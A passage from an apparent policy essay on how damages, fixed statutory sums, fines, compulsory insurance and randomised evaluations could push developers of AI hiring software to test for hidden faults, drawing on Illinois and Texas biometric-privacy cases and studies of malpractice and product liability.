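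But a developer has the same incentive to test whoever receives its money. The EUR 22 million that makes testing worthwhile here is also the fine that was enough in the earlier example, where the regulator finds one fault in ten. An EU legislature that rejects multiplied damages can therefore create the same incentive with fines, if its authorities are as good as claimants at finding faults and are willing to impose fines that large.

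### Fixed sums in Illinois and Texas

Legislatures can also set a fixed sum by law for everyone affected, whatever they lost. The EU did this for air travel in 2004, when it set compensation of EUR 250 to EUR 600 for passengers whose flights airlines cancel at short notice. These awards are not generally considered punitive, although many passengers lose much less. A fixed sum above the typical loss works like a multiplier, and it removes the need to prove each person's loss, the requirement that defeated Lloyd's claim.

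The US states of Illinois and Texas have both regulated the use of fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data for more than fifteen years, but they enforce their laws differently. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets individuals sue. According to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*, a company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one. The state's supreme court decided in 2019 that a person can sue without any injury beyond the violation itself. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, and the money goes to the state.

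| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone affected | The attorney general |
| First case against Facebook | 2015 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Settlement per resident of the state | About $50 | About $45 |

Facebook users in Illinois brought a class action over the company's use of face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs. The judge questioned an initial offer of $550 million and approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. About 1.6 million of the 6.9 million people in the class claimed, and each received nearly $400. Texas sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, in the first case the state had brought under its biometric privacy law, and Meta settled in 2024. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in 2025, but that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing.

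The two settlements cost Meta about the same per resident, so a single public office can deter as strongly as millions of claimants when it acts. But Texas acted seven years after the Illinois users had, over conduct that their lawsuit had already made well known. Illinois claimants have also sued many ordinary employers, often over fingerprint time clocks, whereas Texas pursued two of the richest companies in the world. The maker of the hiring model would therefore have little to fear from the Texas approach.

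The Illinois law also shows how a fixed sum per violation can add up to too much. In 2023 the state's supreme court decided, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, that each scan is a separate violation. An employer with 500 workers who each scan a finger four times a day would record 500,000 scans over 250 working days, which at $1,000 each comes to $500 million a year. White Castle estimated that it could owe its roughly 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. It later settled for about $9.4 million.

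In August 2024 the legislature overturned that decision, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* recounts. Repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation, so the employer with 500 workers would owe $500,000 for negligence. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending when the amendment took effect, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the standards of liability, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) summarises. Texas also amended its law, and since January 2026 companies can use biometric data to train AI models without meeting the law's requirements, unless they do it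 to identify particular people.

Companies did change their practices. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched selfies with paintings. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, after the Illinois settlement and before the Texas lawsuit, and deleted more than a billion face templates. It cited uncertainty about regulation and wider public concern. In 2022 Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, settled an Illinois case by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide.

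None of these changes made a model more accurate. Both laws require notice and consent, so a company can comply by asking permission, deleting data or switching a feature off. A company facing a fixed award will avoid whatever triggers it, so a legislature that wants testing has to make failure to test the trigger.

In the screening example, the fixed sum could be very small. Suppose every applicant can claim it if the company skipped the required test, an opt-out action over the missing test has a 10% chance of success, and ordinary collective damages for the fault are available as before. Skipping the test then costs the company an average of EUR 150,000 for the fault, plus EUR 100,000 for every euro of the fixed sum. Testing and repairing costs EUR 470,000 in all, so the company tests if the sum is above EUR 3.20 per applicant. A funder with a 50% chance of winning would need a sum of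 about EUR 8 to take the case, since 25% of EUR 8 million is EUR 2 million, twice the cost of the action. The court would also need to be able to recognise an empty test, as with a fine for a missing assessment.

### Too many lawsuits, and settlements for the wrong things

Higher awards attract more lawsuits, which changes the chance of liability on which the multiplier depends. William Landes and Richard Posner made this point in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975). A public authority that raises a fine can spend less on catching offenders and still deter them. Private enforcers who keep the fine spend more, because they earn more from each offender they catch. Mitchell Polinsky replied in 1980 that private enforcement can also be too weak, because private enforcers have to cover their costs from what they collect, while a public authority can spend more than it collects if it prevents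 enough harm.

Both can be right about the hiring model. At ordinary awards, no funder would look for the fault, because the resulting action would lose money. At ten times the harm, the funder's share of a successful action would be EUR 15 million. After the costs of the action and an even chance of losing it, each fault found would be worth EUR 6.5 million to the funder. A test costs EUR 400,000 and finds a fault one time in five, so it would bring in EUR 1.3 million on average. Funders would then test every model they could get access to. The chance that a fault leads to a successful action would rise from 10% to about 40%, and the company would expect to pay four times the harm.

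This would probably correct itself if funders could see which companies test. A company that tests and repairs leaves a fault in only one release out of 20. Testing one of its releases would then bring a funder about EUR 260,000 on average, less than the test costs, so funders would stop looking for faults there. Over-enforcement is a greater danger for breaches that are easy to prove, like a missing consent form. In Illinois, a lawyer looking for a claim needed only to learn that an employer had a fingerprint clock.

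Settlement amounts can also be unrelated to the harm done. If defending a case costs EUR 1 million, a company may pay several hundred thousand euros to end a weak one. Suppose claimants can't tell a faulty hiring model from a sound one, so they sue over both and settle each case for EUR 500,000. The company pays this on every release, tested or not, so the payments give it no reason to test and might make the software unprofitable. Damages encourage testing only if testing reduces what a developer pays.

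In *Decoupling Liability* (1991), Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che proposed limiting the number of suits without weakening deterrence by having the defendant pay a large sum, of which the claimant receives part and the state keeps the rest. This works badly for hidden failures that nobody is yet looking for, because only a large reward might make someone look. It suits lawsuits over fingerprint clocks much better, but Illinois instead cut what defendants pay.

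Critics also object that collective actions are expensive for defendants. ECIPE's *Collective Action in the Netherlands* estimates that growing mass litigation could take EUR 5.5 billion off the value of 31 Dutch companies and divert research money to managing legal risk. The estimate relies on American evidence and describes a high-growth scenario, and Dutch courts had not yet awarded anything in such cases. A fall in a company's value is also a poor measure of harm to society if the money compensates people whom the company harmed. The diversion of research money is a more serious objection, but liability is partly meant to move money from adding features to testing them.

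### Would insurers demand testing?

A developer that couldn't pay a large award can insure against it, and the law can require it to do so. Compulsory insurance pays the victims and puts the insurer's own money at stake, so the insurer may charge developers more, or refuse them cover, if they don't test their models.

The screening example shows when this works. Suppose every victim claims, and the law requires the software company, which has EUR 2 million, to carry EUR 6 million of cover. An untested release costs the insurer an average of EUR 1.5 million, and a tested one EUR 300,000. If the premium reflects this difference, the company saves EUR 1.2 million in premiums by spending EUR 440,000 on testing and repairs. As calculated earlier, it would have skipped the test without insurance.

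If the insurer can't tell whether a company tested, it has to charge everyone the same premium, and the company gains nothing from testing. Insurance can then reduce testing. A company with EUR 3 million would test without insurance, to protect its own assets, but would stop if it had full cover at a flat premium. A deductible would restore the incentive only if it exceeded EUR 2.2 million.

Insurance also can't make up for claims that nobody brings. When victims sue one by one, an untested release costs the insurer EUR 7,500, so it would make no sense to demand a EUR 400,000 test. Even with an opt-out action that succeeds 10% of the time, the test saves the insurer only EUR 120,000.

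*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers reduce harm even though insurance can encourage carelessness. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Insurers have enforced private safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win customers, accepted superficial compliance and encouraged clients to hide information. This last practice would be especially harmful with hidden AI failures.

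Trout expects insurance to bring the greatest benefit when it covers catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, and much less when it covers small risks. The hiring fault fits this framework awkwardly because its victims are not the software company's customers, but their losses are small. For the most advanced AI models, Trout recommends a narrow duty to insure against catastrophes, which would not cover hiring software. Ideally, a few large developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer. Developers would not be allowed to insure through their own subsidiaries.

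In October 2020 the European Parliament made a broader proposal, which would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and capped their liability at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for economic loss and property damage. The Commission did not take this up. If a court had treated the 20,000 rejections as one event, the cap would have kept total damages below the EUR 2.2 million at which the test pays for itself, however many victims claimed.

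The terms of the policy matter as much as the amount of cover. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so an insurer selling one-year cover for a hiring model has little reason to care about a fault that will probably surface in year four, when another company may be the insurer. A policy that covers all harm done during the year, whenever the claims arrive, gives the insurer a reason to ask for the test now, but it is harder to price. Some US states also forbid insurance against punitive damages. Where that rule applies to multiplied awards, a small developer has only its own assets to pay the part of the award meant to make up for undetected harm.

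## Checking whether the rules change how much developers test

The calculations so far assume that a developer tests its model when testing costs less than the damages and fines it expects to pay. Real companies may be more careful, or may never make this comparison. Researchers have studied the effects of liability on hospitals and on makers of aircraft, cars and vaccines, but hardly at all on AI developers, so anyone designing a rule has to rely mostly on evidence from other industries.

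### What would count as evidence

The number of fines or lawsuits can't show whether a rule works. An authority that fines nobody may have persuaded every developer to test, or it may never have checked, which is closer to what happened in New York City. Better measures are how many developers run tests that could find a fault, how many faults they fix before release, and how much harm the released models do.

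Even these measures can mislead, because testing can increase recorded faults while reducing harm. Suppose 100 companies each develop a hiring model like the one in the screening example, and 25 of the models have the fault. If no company tests, the companies' records show no faults and all 25 faulty models reach applicants. If every company tests, the records show 20 faults and five faulty models reach applicants. A minister who judged safety by recorded faults would therefore repeal a rule that had reduced the harm by 80%.

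The number of tests can be misleading because a company can easily raise it by running tests that find nothing. Harm matters most, but when victims don't notice it, someone has to measure it.

### Damage caps and preventable hospital errors

Hospitals offer some of the best data on deterrence because their records show many injuries whether or not the patient sues. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that malpractice victims can win for pain and suffering, which made mistakes cheaper for doctors and hospitals. If the threat of damages prevents mistakes, mistakes should have become more common afterwards.

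Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose more in states that capped damages than in states that did not. An earlier draft, Black and Zabinski (2015), describes the method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in states without caps from the change in states with them. If injuries rose from 100 to 118 per 10,000 patients in states with caps and from 100 to 105 in states without them, the method would attribute 13 of the extra 18 to the caps.

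In a review of a draft paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reports a 10% to 15% increase across a broad range of injuries in states that capped damages, compared with 26 states without caps. The increase was gradual, so a study that ended soon after the caps began could have missed it. Deaths did not rise noticeably.

With only five capped states, ordinary margins of error are unreliable, so the draft used a method based on randomisation. Such methods recalculate the effect as if other states had adopted the caps, and count how often chance alone produces an equally large one. There are 169,911 ways to choose five states out of 31.

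The study counts injuries from billing records, which miss many of them, and the result could reflect some other change in the five states at the same time. Engstrom finds the result surprising because only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, one in six valid claims pays nothing, and a doctor's insurance premium rarely depends on her own record.

Most other studies find less of an effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face more liability. Some of them measured more than one outcome.

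| Outcome | Studies that found no association | Studies that found some association |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as preventable injuries and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

Associations are least common for readmissions and deaths, which depend on many things besides the quality of care. A study of AI models should therefore measure the faults themselves rather than outcomes such as how many people over 50 are out of work.

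A study may also find "no association" because it was too small to detect one. If caps raise injuries by 12% and a study's margin of error is 20 percentage points, it will usually find no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, objects that the review pooled subtle legal changes with other measures of liability, and that this may have hidden real effects. It adds that doctors often don't know the law well enough to respond to it. Software companies with legal departments should know it better.

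Researchers disagree about whether caps change the threat of a lawsuit. Donohue and Ho found no evidence that caps affect the number of claims. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that claims mostly fall, and that caps reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a null result may show only that a study was imprecise, and that most of the older studies predate the discovery of a bias that arises when states adopt a law at different times.

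In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital discharge records to study the effects of changes in the standard of care that courts expect. Care seemed to improve where the standard rose, and according to Courtemanche and Garuccio the gains came in areas where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found no decline where the standard fell, or after caps on damages. Doctors may keep good habits after legal pressure eases. If developers do the same, the effect of repealing a rule would not show what introducing it had achieved.

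The other finding comes from US military bases, where doctors are immune from malpractice suits by active-duty patients, a more drastic change than any cap. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber found fewer diagnostic procedures and less hospital spending for these patients. A later study by Frakes and Gruber found that immunity led to more caesarean sections but had no detectable effect on birth outcomes. Liability therefore made doctors run more tests, but the evidence from births doesn't show that patients were better off. A developer might likewise run tests that look good in court but find few faults.

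The hospital studies apply only partly to hidden AI failures. A patient injured in surgery at least knows which hospital operated on her, and her claim may be worth a lot. If 2% of victims sue, five in six of those win and the average award is $300,000, a hospital expects to pay $5,000 per victim. The software company in the screening example expects to pay EUR 1.50. The studies therefore provide some evidence about a faulty triage tool that delays cancer diagnoses, where each claim is large, but little about a hiring model. Even a firm finding that damages caps cause injuries would not show that an expected payment of EUR 1.50 prevents any harm.

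Courtemanche and Garuccio's review is also relevant to harm that several companies cause together. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant. Many US states have limited this rule, so that a defendant with a small share of the fault pays only that share. Six results on births showed better care after such reforms, three showed no change and none showed worse care. Perhaps doctors took more care once they could no longer rely on the hospital to pay. EU law lets a victim claim the whole sum from either the developer or the deployer, so the developer's incentive depends on whether a deployer that has paid can recover the developer's share from it.

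### Does product liability make widely sold products safer?

Product makers resemble software companies more than doctors do. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability adds little safety to products such as cars and drugs, and probably costs more than it is worth. Buyers already avoid products they know to be dangerous and regulators set standards, so liability improves safety only if it adds to the effect of both. Their evidence comes mainly from three industries in which liability grew quickly.

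| Product | What changed | What happened to safety | Why the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates fell more slowly than before 1970 | Early improvements may have been the easiest |
| Cars | Lawsuits over crash safety became more common between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths | National death rates can hide a small effect |
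| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same | Makers had few ways to change it |

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that none of these studies tests the claim. The studies examine whether safety improved when US courts moved from negligence to stricter liability for defects. They can't show how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue, a change Polinsky and Shavell propose considering for some products. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell demand statistical proof that liability works but accept much weaker evidence that markets and regulators do. Lawsuits also create news that alerts buyers and regulators, so a study that credits a recall to bad publicity may overlook the lawsuit that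 caused the publicity.

The reply is right about what the studies measured, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The dispute matters less for hidden failures than it seems, because Polinsky and Shavell accept that markets may fail to make a product safe if the harm is small, hard to attribute or slow to appear. They also see a stronger case for liability towards strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because a company does not lose customers by harming people who never buy from it. A rejected applicant is a stranger to the software company in the same way. Their scepticism therefore doesn't apply to the hiring model, but the studies also don't show that liability would make its developer test it.

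#### How much liability, and who notices the risk

In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Kip Viscusi summarises his work with Michael Moore, which found that firms with low liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, while firms with very high costs spent less. Viscusi also compared US states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no significant difference in a long list of risks, from chemical spills to fatal medical errors. Only a handful of states ban such awards, however, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

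Research spending is a poor measure of testing, since a company can spend more on new features and nothing on finding faults. Still, the screening example lies at the low end of Viscusi's range. The software company's liability of EUR 30,000 for a faulty release is far below the level that drives firms out of a market.

Viscusi also describes an experiment in which mock jurors punished a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save than if it had done no such analysis. They did so even though the company had valued those lives as highly as the government does. This supports the earlier concern that a test report can hurt its owner in court, which gives developers a reason not to write things down. The effect should be weaker in the EU, where courts rarely award punitive damages, but a judge there may still dislike a memo that puts a price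 on wrongly rejected applicants.

#### What happened when makers lost less

Some studies examine what happens when the law removes liability. In 1994 Congress ended the liability of small-aircraft makers for most accidents involving planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents became less frequent afterwards, apparently because owners flew more carefully once they could no longer expect to sue the maker. The age limit makes this one of the cleaner comparisons, but it can't show whether makers design new planes less carefully. The effect also depends on victims being able to protect themselves, which job applicants can't do.

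Liability can also reduce safety by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), whom Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that strict liability increased accidents in small aircraft because fewer people bought new planes and more flew old ones. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market might have a similar effect. If testing makes new hiring software more expensive, employers may keep their old, untested models for longer.

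A study of medical devices suggests that users' liability for harm can influence what makers develop. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that device patents fell after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, most of all in fields where doctors are most likely to face a claim. Customers who fear lawsuits apparently want better devices. The comparison with AI is limited because patents don't measure safety testing, and a doctor who harms a patient is far easier to identify than an employer whose software rejected somebody. But if employers did face serious claims, they might ask developers for test results, which would give developers a commercial reason to produce them.

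The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* allows another useful comparison. It protects makers of devices that went through full approval from many damages claims, but it doesn't protect makers of most devices that took a quicker route. Comparing recalls of the two groups before and after 2008 would show whether protected makers became less careful, if the regulator treated the two groups alike throughout.

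### Privacy rules and breach notices

The GDPR lets researchers study a duty that mainly public authorities enforce. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the advertising, analytics and other technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, sites used about 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, that reduction had largely disappeared.

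One possible explanation is that companies prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when few fines followed. If so, a developer might test carefully in December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for hiring software start, and stop a year later. An evaluation that ended after six months would then overstate the effect. The researchers could also see every website's suppliers from the outside, but outsiders can't see whether a software company tested its model, so the company has less reason to change how it tests.

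Breach notification laws are a closer match for hidden failures, because they force a company to tell people about harm they would otherwise not have noticed. In 2003, US states began requiring companies to notify customers whose data they had lost. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states that adopted these laws in different years, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%.

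That is a small gain, and some of it may have come from customers cancelling their cards after the letter arrived, not from better security. An applicant who learns that a model scored her wrongly two years ago has no comparable way to limit the harm. A company also has to know about a breach before it can report it, and thieves sometimes reveal one by selling the data. Nothing similar reveals a faulty scoring model, so a duty to notify applicants would probably have less effect than the breach laws unless it came with a duty to test.

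### Studies that compare lawsuits with regulators

Nearly all of this research measures one tool at a time. The hospital studies examine changes in liability, and the website study examines a regulation. Comparing their results can't show which tool is stronger, because the studies also differ in industry, decade, outcome and who enforces the law. Illinois and Texas look like a fairer comparison, since they have similar biometric laws that are enforced privately in Illinois and publicly in Texas. But the outcome there was consent, not accuracy.

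The best direct comparison concerns cars. John Graham studied why manufacturers acted on five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and the Jeep CJ's roll bar. According to Polinsky and Shavell, he found that manufacturers responded mainly to concern for their reputation and pressure from regulators. Liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, though it may have been sufficient for some and sped up others. Graham also analyzed data from 1950 to 1988 and found that federal regulation was a main reason road deaths fell, while liability had no measurable effect. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that he measured liability crudely, by counting reported court cases in a legal database.

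In 1983 George Eads and Peter Reuter got a different ranking from interviews with executives of large manufacturers, who said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did. The executives added that they rarely learned from lawsuits what to change. Neither ranking is conclusive, because executives may overstate a threat they would like lawmakers to reduce, and Graham had to judge motives from the outside.

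According to both studies, lawsuits can make a company worry about safety without telling it what to do, whereas a regulation can specify the change. Companies mostly lack this worry when a failure is hidden. The Pinto's fires were visible and made the news, so Graham could study how Ford reacted to them. A regulator could find a faulty hiring model without such an event, but only by inspecting the model.

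There seems to be no comparable interview study of AI developers, but one would be worth doing if the questions were specific. If asked why they test, most companies will say they care about quality. Asking engineers about the last test they added and the last one they dropped, who asked for each change, and what it cost would be more informative. Answers that mention a customer's contract, a lawyer's memo or an inspector's letter would show which pressure reaches the people who do the testing.

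### Designing an evaluation for a new rule

Suppose a country wants to require the test in the screening example, and 200 companies each release one hiring model a year. The country could randomly choose 100 companies to comply in the first year and require the others to comply a year later. During the first year, the two groups should differ only by chance and in whether the rule applies to them.

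The comparison stops being simple once the second group joins. Suppose the share of companies that run a proper test develops like this:

| Group | Before the rule | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in year 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Starts in year 2 | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The rule raises testing by 30 percentage points in its first year for both groups. Between year 1 and year 2, the second group gains 30 points and the first gains 20, so a researcher who compares these changes would see a rule that seems to have added only 10. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn about this bias in older studies. Researchers can avoid it by comparing companies under the rule only with companies that it doesn't cover yet.

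The companies in the second group know the rule is coming, and some will start testing before it applies to them. Employers may also start to ask every supplier for a test report. Both would make the groups more alike, so the rule would look less effective than it is. The authority should therefore record how much companies test before anyone announces the rule.

The AI Act happens to contain a rough version of such a design. Its main duties start eight months earlier for AI used in hiring, credit and similar areas than for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so researchers could compare the two groups during those months. The comparison would be weak because medical device makers already have to prove that their products are safe. Lawmakers would learn much more from a lottery within one kind of software.

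#### Measuring the tests with planted faults

To find out how good a company's test is, the authority can use the inspector's check with ten planted faults. The company must repeat the test it ran before its last release rather than design a new one, and a company that never tested scores zero. The check is fairly cheap because the expensive part of the test, the recruiters' judgements of 1,000 applications, doesn't depend on the model and can be reused for all ten copies.

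Studies that use planted faults also need fewer companies than studies that use other measures. Suppose one company in ten runs a proper test without the rule, and six in ten do with it. The table shows how many releases the authority would have to examine in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Measure | Without the rule | With the rule | Releases needed in each group |
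|---|---|---|---|
| The company's test finds at least five of ten planted faults | 10% | 60% | Fewer than 20 |
| The company repaired a fault before release | 2% | 12% | About 100 |
| The authority's own full test finds a fault in the released model | 18% | 10% | About 300 |

The measure in the last row is the most direct one for harm, but it is almost useless in practice because it would take 600 tests at EUR 400,000 each, or EUR 240 million, and the country has only 200 companies. Planting faults at 40 companies would cost about EUR 2 million if each visit costs as much as the EUR 50,000 inspection assumed earlier. The authority can collect repair figures from all 200 companies, but it should check a sample, since a company could record a corrected typing error as a repaired fault.

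The planted faults show whether companies could find a fault, and the repairs show whether they acted on what they found. If companies find more of the planted faults but repairs don't increase, they are probably testing and then ignoring the results, as the software company did in the earlier example when it faced only a fine for skipping the test. The authority should publish the margin of error with each figure. Otherwise people will use a study of 30 companies that finds "no effect" to argue for repeal.

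#### Companies just above and below a threshold

Where a lottery is politically impossible, a size threshold can partly replace it. The AI Act sets a lower limit on fines for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of EUR 150 million risks a fine of at most EUR 4.5 million if it qualifies for the lower limit, but up to EUR 15 million if it is slightly too large. Companies just above and just below the threshold are otherwise much alike, so a jump in testing at the threshold would suggest that the size of the fine affects how much developers test.

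The comparison fails if companies stay small on purpose, for example by moving staff to a separate firm. An unusually large number of companies just below the line would suggest this. The comparison also needs enough companies near the line. Detecting a rise in testing from 10% to 60% would again take fewer than 20 companies on each side, but detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200, and the EU may not have that many developers of hiring software near that size.

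Comparing developers on either side of a threshold for fines would show only the effect of public enforcement. Comparing countries by how easily victims can sue won't tell us much either, because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them.

#### Testing inspections against claims

A country could compare the two tools directly by giving different companies different threats. Before release, the authority would tell one randomly chosen group that it will inspect a quarter of their models. It would tell a second group that it will write to every applicant whom a faulty model wrongly rejected and explain how to claim damages. A third group would get neither message. The authority can't randomly assign the right to sue, but it can choose whom to inform. It would have to test at least a sample of the second group's models itself to find faults to write about.

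In the screening example, if one in ten of the people who get a letter sues and wins, the company has reason to repair a fault it knows about but not to look for one. The letters should therefore increase repairs of known faults in the second group, but not the number of tests. If companies in that group also started testing more, they would have to be worried about something the example leaves out or underestimates, such as legal bills, losing customers or bad press.
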